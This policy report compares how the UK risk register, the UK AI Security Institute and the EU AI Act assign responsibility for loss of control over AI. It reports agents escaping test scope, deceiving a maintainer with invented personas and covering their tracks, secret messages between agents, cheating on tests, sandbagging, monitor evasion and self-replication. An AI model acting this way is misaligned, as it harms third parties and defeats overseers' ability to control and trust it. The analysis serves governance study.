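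The most severe risks get more attention. After the public inquiry into COVID-19, the UK government reported that the Cabinet Office and lead departments had renewed the governance of each catastrophic risk, under a single committee of ministers. Such risks can also receive funding. A new pandemic strategy comes with about £1 billion for health protection, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026).

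Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, defended the lead-department model before a UK parliamentary committee. His first reason was that departments hold the statutory powers and oversee the public bodies that do the work, so a different system would require transferring those powers or working through the departments anyway. The argument is persuasive for floods and power cuts, where the powers exist.

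### Attacks and accidents

The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* website divides risks into malicious threats, from people "who seek to do us harm", and non-malicious ones, such as accidents and natural hazards. The 2023 edition followed this division, with separate themes for cyber risks and for "accidents and systems failures". This is a separate list, in the terms used for the American documents, and it applies to every kind of danger.

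The register includes software failures among its non-malicious risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, though nobody had attacked them. The 2026 edition has a new entry, "digital resilience failure", that draws on this outage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported the entry alongside new ones for cyberattacks on digital infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems.

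The division also affects the likelihood scores. Officials estimate the chance of a malicious event over two years, because threats change quickly, but they use five years for a non-malicious one. The same yearly risk can therefore score higher if it is classed as non-malicious. For example, a disaster with a 2% chance of happening in any year has about a 4% chance over two years, which earns a score of 3, and almost a 10% chance over five years, which earns a 4.

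The five-year window has a drawback for AI. The government uses two years for malicious risks because malicious threats can change much more quickly than hazards, but the behaviour and skills of AI agents change at least as fast as those of criminals. A five-year estimate of AI accident risk made in early 2026 would have needed revision by the autumn.

The word "threat" can exclude accidents. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". An agent that nobody instructed can't be a threat under this definition, however much damage it does, but it can still be a risk, and the British system assigns risks to departments.

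### AI among the chronic risks

Before misaligned AI appeared in the register, the British government promised in its first National AI Strategy to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AI seriously. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, quotes this promise.

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor, which also noted that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to the dangers of automated systems. The foreword describes AI as a transforming technology that brings opportunities and "a number of risks". The register covered AI in its chapter on chronic risks, not among the 89 risks that officials scored.

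In July 2025 the UK government published its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. It covers 26 chronic risks under seven themes, with AI under technology and cybersecurity. CSER reported that a House of Lords committee had earlier criticised the NSRA for neglecting risks that emerge slowly or are unlikely to occur within two years. The new analysis partly met that criticism.

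The 2026 register kept this arrangement. The government's guide describes acute risks as discrete events that need a sudden emergency response, like a fire or a terrorist attack. It describes chronic risks as those that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life over many years, and gives climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as examples.

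### What a chronic risk gets, and what it lacks

Whenever officials update the NSRA or the register, the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in their scenarios or make them worse. The department responsible for the electricity grid should therefore consider what AI could do to the grid. The government has also published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, whose foreword describes it as a practical planning tool for businesses, academics and civil society.

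The National Risk Register does not score AI itself from 1 to 5 or place it on the chart that ranks the country's risks. It has no reasonable worst-case scenario for a loss of control over AI, so local planners and companies have nothing specific to prepare for. The August 2023 list of lead departments covers 46 types of emergency, from plant pests to dam failures, but no AI emergency.

The requirement to consider AI in other scenarios can also lead departments back to misuse. The guide's example of how AI affects the register is cyberattacks that AI makes faster, cheaper and easier to launch. A department could follow that example and never consider an AI agent acting without instructions.

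The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published a month before the register, helps policymakers think about several possible futures. It carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy, and no department has to stockpile anything or hold an exercise because of it.

Loss of control over AI is partly a chronic risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two different risks. If people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can't take them back, there may be no single event that prompts an emergency response. But agents that break out of a test and spread through other people's networks over a weekend fit the government's definition of an acute risk.

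The government already splits other subjects this way. It treats climate change as a chronic risk but heatwaves and floods as acute ones, and it separates antimicrobial resistance, which is chronic, from an outbreak of a new disease, which is acute. Officials could keep AI in the chronic analysis and add a sudden loss of control to the register without changing their method.

### Two blackouts

Suppose that AI agents, without being told to, escape from a company's test, get into the electricity grid's control systems while looking for more computing power, and black out all of Great Britain. In a second case, hackers working for a hostile state cause the same blackout.

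A national power outage has its own entry in the register, with its impact rated catastrophic. Under the 2023 list, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero leads on electricity disruption in Great Britain whether the cause is a cyberattack or a software failure, and it would use the same emergency plan for both. Either way, hospitals would need backup generators, and water, fuel and communications would soon start to fail.

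This is deliberate. The government prepares for the consequences that many risks share, regardless of their cause. For much of the damage that AI agents could do, the lead department would be the same as for an attack, but there are exceptions:

| Damage | Lead after a hostile attack | Lead if nobody intended it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity fails in Great Britain | Energy Security and Net Zero | Energy Security and Net Zero |
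| Banks can't make payments | Treasury | Treasury |
| Satellite services fail | Defence, with Science, Innovation and Technology | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Air traffic stops | Transport, with the Home Office | Transport |
| A factory in England releases toxic chemicals | Home Office | Health and Safety Executive, with the department for that industry |

In the last three rows, officials need to know the intent before they know who is in charge, and establishing it may take time. In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions suffered what the prime minister called an attack. Investigators were still looking for its cause when *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reported that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools.

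The cases differ more over the cause of the blackout. For the hackers, the register has an entry on cyberattacks, with a moderate impact score. According to The Record, an earlier edition included the hostile version of this example, an attack that destroys or encrypts data and brings down the whole grid. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps victims of such attacks, and prosecutors can bring charges under the Computer Misuse Act. DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) has a chapter on who is accountable for cyber risk inside government. In 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials are likely to rehearse for hostile attacks in the largest home defence exercise in decades.

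The closest entry for the agents is digital resilience failure, whose impact is rated "significant", one step above the cyberattack's. It fits badly because engineers can withdraw a faulty update without it copying itself to another server. To stop the agents, somebody would have to find every running copy, persuade or order companies to switch off machines, and work out from the training records what the agents might do next. The energy department's plan for a blackout would restore the power, but the agents might turn it off again.

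The 2023 list has a rule for emergencies with no obvious lead department. The Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which department to appoint, and coordinates the response until then. Someone would therefore take charge, but only after the emergency had begun and without a tested plan.

### Questions and answers before July 2026

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that studies extreme risks, reported on how prepared the UK was for AI emergencies. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon (Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*), the think tank concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and criticised the reliance on voluntary commitments from AI companies.

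This finding weakens McGuinness's argument for AI risks. The lead-department model works because the lead department has the power to act. If no department can order an AI company to shut down a model, naming one as the lead would make it responsible for a problem it lacks the power to solve.

Security officials were also thinking about accidents. A House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control quotes a speech in which Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. He expected MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, to be thinking about this already.

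On 3 February 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a second report, *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*. Seventeen days later an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept its own register of AI risks, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

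Officials had therefore considered such an event and recorded it, but a department's internal register gives hospitals and county councils no guidance on what to prepare for. In his answer, Jarvis did not name a lead for the response. A week later Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, answered another question by describing a "long-term, science-led approach" to emerging AI risks, including very rapid progress. When the new register came out in July, the additions ministers announced included democratic interference and several kinds of cyberattack, but not loss of control.

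### Changes since July 2026

Eight days after the register appeared, the government abolished DSIT. Under its *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and telecoms went to the culture department. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought DSIT had been a rare example of a well-planned new department, because it brought related subjects together.

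The move may still have made it clearer who would lead in an AI emergency. The Cabinet Office appoints the lead department, which is usually the one that makes policy on the subject. The Cabinet Office now makes AI policy, so under its own rule it would lead.

The government can formally make a department responsible for a risk, but that arrangement can be fragile. In December 2025, the prime minister told Parliament that responsibility for policy and response on severe space weather, such as a solar storm that disables satellites, was moving from the energy department to DSIT (Starmer, 2025). Seven months later DSIT was abolished, and the fact sheet on its abolition did not mention space weather.

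In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026), by now minister for AI, promised a "specialist capability" for major incidents with AI agents. The government was "developing our plans" with the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the culture department for responding when agents cause serious harm, but the statement did not name a lead for the response. The Cabinet Office conceded in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

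In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect child workers had achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with just four inspectors. That example is a good standard for judging the new plans. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, but its work is testing, which is different from running a national emergency.

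Narayan also proposed using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The bill tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres. Ministers were considering whether it could also cover loss of control and the reporting of near misses. By 30 November the commitments were firmer, but they were about attacks. The Prime Minister's Office said the bill would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, and it announced only one amendment, for a review of whether the rules should cover government services.

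On the same day, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The Budget had added £500 million to test frontier AI, fund cyber defences that use AI, and protect schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not say how much of this, if any, would pay for planning for AI emergencies. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December.

### The five questions

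| Question | Acute risks in the 2026 register | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Malicious or non-malicious | Chronic, as part of AI in general |
| Responsible body | A lead department for each risk | Probably the Cabinet Office, which now makes AI policy; response plans unfinished |
| Money | Depends on the risk; about £1 billion for pandemic measures | No separate sum announced |
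| Measurement | Likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5 | No public score; scenarios in DSIT's former register |
| Incident reporting | Serious cyberattacks on essential services within 24 hours, once the bill passes | Near-miss reporting under consideration |

The UK fits poorly with the claim that grouping accidents with misuse leaves no one responsible for loss of control. The register separates accidents from attacks, yet loss of control still had no lead department in the 2023 list, apparently because officials had classed AI as a chronic risk. The government first publicly promised a response plan in October 2026, in a statement largely about cyber defence, and ministers are considering rules on loss of control for a cybersecurity bill. Grouping loss of control with cybersecurity did not prevent this work and may have sped it up, since a suitable bill was already before Parliament.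 The summer's escapes are a more likely reason for the timing than any change of category.

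## The UK AI Security Institute: a change of name and what it still studies

The AI Security Institute is a British public body that tests frontier models and researches how to keep them under control. It was studying loss of control almost three years before ministers promised a plan for responding to it. In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute and gave it a new list of dangers, but said its work would stay the same. Like the American testing centre, it has worked under two successive lists.

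### Two lists, fifteen months apart

For the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British hosts chose two subjects, misuse and loss of control, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* describes them as separate risks. The AI Safety Institute, which the government founded that month, started with a similar list. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out four areas for early tests:

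- dual-use capabilities, meaning what a model could do for hackers, propagandists or people who want weapons;
- societal impacts, such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy;
- system safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards resist attack;
- loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

This is a separate list. The department described the failures in the last group as "accidents", and its definition of AI safety covered harms that "could be deliberate or accidental". It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from malicious attackers. Under those definitions, an institute for AI security would have done only a small part of the original job.

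Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

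All the examples in the announcement involve people who mean harm, and it doesn't mention loss of control. But Kyle also said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change".

Some readers relied on the list of threats rather than the reassurance. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* concluded that the institute would turn to cybersecurity and crime. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the change as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security.

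Ten days later, Kyle gave Parliament a broader list that included misalignment, which his earlier description of the institute's purpose had left out. In the written statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, he cited the warning in Bengio's international report that risks may come from malicious actors and also "from the models themselves". He called the institute "critical" to dealing with these risks.

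### Research, staff and money after the change

The institute's publications show more clearly what it still studies. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after the announcement, the AI Security Institute outlined its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". That spring it published a paper on how to evaluate controls on AI agents, a set of self-replication tests called RepliBench, and a research agenda. In November it reported testing three Claude models for misalignment, one of them before its release.

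The institute continued this work in April 2026, when it tested whether frontier models would sabotage AI safety research. In July its Control Red Team reported on attempts to get past the monitors that AI companies use internally. The same month, the institute found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, a problem that the US centre had also studied.

The new list added work on crime. For instance, the institute developed a way to measure how much models help with fraud, and worked on preventing AI-generated images of child abuse. But it seems to have kept its research on loss of control as well.

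The AI Security Institute now lists seven examples of its research areas. Alignment, control and autonomy deal at least partly with what AI systems do without being asked, while cyber misuse and safeguards deal with people who intend harm. The list no longer includes bias, but the other two areas, human influence and societal resilience, continue parts of the old programme on societal impacts.

| | Before the change of name | After it |
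|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 23 researchers recruited by February 2024; more than 30 in the team that May | More than 100 specialists in October 2026 |
| Core funding | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, then a conditional promise of yearly funding until the end of the decade | Probably a little under $90 million a year |
| Research grants | Up to £200,000 each for projects on systemic AI safety | £27 million in total for alignment research, with partners |

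The early staff figures come from progress reports by the AI Safety Institute. The estimate of current funding is inferred from Transformer's ratio of almost six to one between the institute and its American counterpart. There is no published figure for how much of the core budget goes to work on loss of control.

New money may be even harder to trace, because the Budget's £500 million has to cover cyber defences as well as tests of frontier AI. It comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

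The institute's Alignment Project gives outside researchers grants to work on making AI systems behave as intended. On 19 February 2026, a year after the change of name, the institute announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. That would be an average of £450,000 per project if the first 60 received all of it. The total is more than the American centre's annual budget, but some of it comes from the partners, so the British government itself has committed less than £27 million.

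### Can models copy themselves, and do they hide what they can do?

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out on 18 December 2025 and draws on two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems. Its section on loss of control, separate from those on cyber and biological capabilities, concentrates on two abilities.

The first is self-replication. To spread across the internet, a model would have to obtain its own weights and computing power, install itself on the new machines and stay there. RepliBench breaks this into small tasks, such as buying computing time from a cloud provider or passing banks' identity checks. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

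The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks were simplified and a real attempt would require completing a series of steps undetected. For example, if a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would have only about a 13% chance of completing all four. Like other tests of capability, RepliBench doesn't show whether a model would try any of this without being asked.

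The second ability is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that did this could hide a dangerous skill until after its release. The institute confirmed that some models can sandbag when told to, subtly enough to evade automated monitors.

Staff ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests to find out whether models also underperform on purpose when they aren't prompted to. It found no case where a model reasoned about doing so, although a few models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. This is weak reassurance, because the monitor can read only what a model writes down.

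The institute therefore also tried deception probes, which look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. In small models, the probes worked on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read the output got worse as the tasks got harder. Both methods became less accurate when a larger model did a more complex task with external tools. One likely reason is that a deliberate mistake can look just like an accidental one.

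It is also difficult to hide from an AI agent that it is being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent in a sandbox and took steps to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

### The institute's own accident

In December 2025, the institute had no evidence that models replicated themselves or sandbagged spontaneously. Seven months later, agents in one of its tests deceived people on the open internet without being told to.

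The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that staff ran 122 times with seven models. On 28 July 2026 the security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and contained the incident within about an hour. Across ten of the runs, agents had taken 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

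In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the agents had not escaped from anything. It had assumed that models with alignment training would leave strangers alone without being told, so it had not instructed them to. The agents' behaviour would probably still be a control incident under the US guidance of October 2026, whose definition includes implicit limits. Some prompts were faulty and made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but the agents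 sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

The institute told GitHub, which hosts the project, about the incident and worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted. It also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation and planned an independent review by METR. British law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents, so the institute largely had to decide for itself whom to tell.

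The institute's response was very different from the response to the Hugging Face intrusion, where the first report went to the FBI and the training records stayed with OpenAI. This time a security team noticed the problem, and colleagues in the same organisation could study why the model had behaved that way. The institute examined the case as both a cybersecurity problem and an alignment problem. On 23 October it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. In September it had also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Making one organisation responsible for both accidents and attacks helped in this case because its staff included people who understood misalignment.

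### Access by invitation

When the department founded the institute, it said the new body was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute's tests depended then, and still depend, on companies agreeing to provide access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But they point out that it relies on the goodwill of the frontier labs, and that its access has been under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

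The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, examined these limits in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) names ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including no legal right to test models, no compulsory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments of safety differ.

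The institute's alignment researchers would probably be interested in the hospital's purchasing agent, which lies about dropping a supplier, but they would have no right to see it. If its developer let them test it and then ignored their findings, they could warn ministers but could not order a change.

On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. They were highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Burnham made control over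 AI the first of four principles that he wants other countries to accept during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

### Plans for legislation

Britain has no law specifically on frontier models. In October, the Cabinet Office described the idea of using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against loss of control, with the aim of protecting essential services such as hospitals.

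The government may be seeking much stronger powers. On 24 October, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had tabled a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passed such a clause and ministers let the institute use it, the institute would no longer depend on invitations. But the Prime Minister's Office did not mention the clause when it described the bill on 30 November. The clause would also be difficult to enforce against a company in California or China that had little to lose in Britain.

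The MPs on the committee want more than one bill. They recommend a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with targeted rules, digital rights, offences for misusing models and an international convention. Of these, the duty matters most for accidents, because it could apply whether or not anyone intended the harm. An offence of misuse would have the same problem of intent as existing hacking laws.

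### Joint tests with the Americans

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Later that year they jointly tested two American models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They kept working together after both were renamed. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its cyber capabilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. The Cabinet Office said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government.

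Hacking is on both bodies' current lists, so it is an easy subject to agree on. The British institute alone published the 2026 findings on sabotage and unsanctioned attacks.

### The five questions

| Question | Founding document, 2023 | Announcement of February 2025 | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Separate: loss of control is one of four areas | Silent: only weapons, cyberattacks and crime as examples | Alignment, control and autonomy are research areas |
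| Responsible body | The institute, for tests and research | The institute, for "serious" security risks | The institute for research; departments for the response |
| Money | £100 million at the start, for all risks | No sum | £27 million for alignment grants, with partners; core budget not divided by risk |
| Measurement | Plans to test deception, replication and resistance to intervention | None named for loss of control | Self-replication, sandbagging, sabotage and cheating |
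| Incident reporting | Voluntary channels | None | Voluntary; rules under consideration |

### Protection or a narrower remit?

The new name may have protected alignment research by making it sound like national security. The timing is consistent with this. In the week of the announcement, Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris, and *Computing* suggested the government might be following the United States towards lighter regulation. Four months later the American institute lost "safety" from its name, and its mandate no longer mentions autonomy. The British institute kept its research on loss of control and then gained staff and grant money. However, Kyle's public explanations did not mention protecting this research, and the rapid progress of AI would have been a good reason to expand it under any name.

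The other reading is that the label limits what the institute can study and fund. The clearest evidence is bias, which the government ruled out in the announcement itself. A biased algorithm is usually an unintended failure, and biased risk scores were among the failures that Hoffmann found in recorded incidents. Under its new name, the institute seems to still study accidents that could threaten the state, but not this kind, which already harms people. The label did not exclude every social harm, though, since the trends report also covers emotional dependence on chatbots.

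The evidence so far favours the first reading for loss of control. The announcement did not mention this risk, but the institute went on to fund research on it and measure it more fully than any of the American bodies did. This counts against the claim that nobody works on accidents when a government list omits them.

The American testing centre moved the other way, perhaps because its new list was part of its mandate, whereas the British list appeared in a press release. The AI Security Institute's formal mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It doesn't specify any particular risk, so the institute's scientists can study misalignment but aren't obliged to. A future minister could end that work without changing the mission, and could cite the 2025 announcement in support.

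## The EU AI Act and its code of practice: loss of control as a risk of its own

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess large-scale risks, and its code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. A single office in Brussels checks their work. The office already had a channel for reports of unintended failures when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it could not enforce the rules until three weeks after the break-in.

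The Act passed in 2024 and takes effect in stages. The latest amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems but keep the main duties on the most capable models, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new wording shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

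### A definition without intent

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as recruitment tools, and for the general-purpose models that many systems are built on. The rules for models cover loss of control as a type of "systemic risk". A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and companies that depend on them.

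This definition does not depend on anyone's intent, so a model that helps a terrorist and a model that escapes its developer's control can both meet it if the effects are large enough.

The law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported.

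The European Commission's *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's binding articles, does mention intent. It cites "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is almost the wording of the Bletchley Declaration. The recital also lists models that copy themselves or train other models, along with weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation, and does not rank any of these dangers above the others.

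Article 55 sets out what developers of these models must do:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack.

The article does not name loss of control, so a developer that read only the binding text could plausibly decide that the risk was too speculative to assess. The code of practice makes that much harder.

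### The four specified risks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with these duties. Independent experts wrote it, including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. As CSET explains, their developers must assess four specified risks, whatever other risks they find.

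| Specified risk | What it covers | Does it need a person who means harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging | Usually, though accidents count too |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure | Usually |
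| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do | Usually |

This is a separate list, more specific than most of the American and British examples. The code links loss of control to causes such as misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and power-seeking. Stix and colleagues point out that the code, unlike the *International AI Safety Report*, doesn't imply that the loss is irreversible. A weekend-long struggle to stop an agent might therefore count if the possible effects were large enough to be systemic.

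The July intrusion could fit two rows of the table, because the agents carried out a cyberattack and did so against their developer's wishes. In the EU, unlike in the United States, a developer sends the report to the same office under either heading, so misclassifying the incident matters less.

### Which properties of a model developers examine

The code directs developers to look at three sources of risk. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as hacking, planning over long periods or evading oversight. Propensities are what it tends to do, and affordances are the tools, access and freedom that people give it.

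The propensities are most relevant to accidents. They include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and what the code calls "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for duties that the law would impose on a person in the same position. OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and used stolen credentials to get test answers, so they would have scored badly on all three. Like California's clause on unsupervised crime, the test for lawlessness can be applied without establishing what any human intended.

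Affordances are easier to check than propensities. A developer can count the accounts an agent may use, or see whether its sandbox can reach the internet, without guessing how the agent will behave when it detects no monitoring.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

Before selling a model in the EU, a developer that follows the code goes through a full cycle of assessment:

1. It identifies the systemic risks, including the four specified ones, and writes scenarios for each.
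2. It analyses each risk. This involves gathering outside evidence such as incident records and forecasts, testing the model, modelling how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and severe it would be.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set out in advance in its safety framework.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Developers also run lighter tests during development, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power, and keep monitoring the model after release. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework must include an estimate of when a model will reach the next level of risk, so that officials get some warning.

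The third step is the weak point because the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them, and the AI Office can challenge them, but the code sets no common limit. Companies define their risk levels by what a model can do, and can choose to add what it tends to do. That works well for weapons, but for loss of control it could put two equally capable models on the same level even if one of them regularly ignores its instructions.

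### How soon a company has to report

In July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Malfunctioning" clearly includes accidents. This threshold is far lower than the one American states set for a catastrophic risk.

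Under the code, the deadline depends on the harm:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The second row goes beyond the Act's definition, which does not mention cybersecurity breaches. This addition is important for loss of control because a model that had copied itself to an outside server might not yet have harmed anyone, and California's law would normally require an injury first.

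The reporting period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July to report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, highlights a commitment to track and document relevant information before any serious incident occurs, which partly helps companies that are slow to understand their own logs. According to the code, such evidence is often scattered and may be overwritten before anyone knows it is needed.

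Companies have to consider near misses when they review their own assessments, but they only have to report serious incidents. OpenAI would probably not have reported the agents' first unauthorised connections to the internet in May.

### Who has signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Meta is the most prominent developer to refuse. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers loss of control, as Tech Policy Press noted.

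Refusing to sign does not remove Meta's legal duties. Meta has to show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information than signatories receive. It could argue that an adequate assessment need not cover all four specified risks. That argument would be difficult to win because the code is in force and recital 110 supports the code, but nobody has tested it in court.

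### The AI Office's powers, staff and money

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. Christoph contrasts this central enforcement with EU data protection law, which 27 national systems have enforced at different speeds.

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but for a year the office could only engage with companies informally. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. In an extreme case the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for negligence as well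 as intentional breaches, so it largely avoids the problem of intent in American hacking law.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named loss of control among the risks that developers must address and referred to recent public concern about "AI acting outside human control". The announcement described a panel of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office. The panel can issue a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert gives the office grounds to evaluate the model without waiting for a report from the company. Employees can report concerns through a confidential whistleblower tool.

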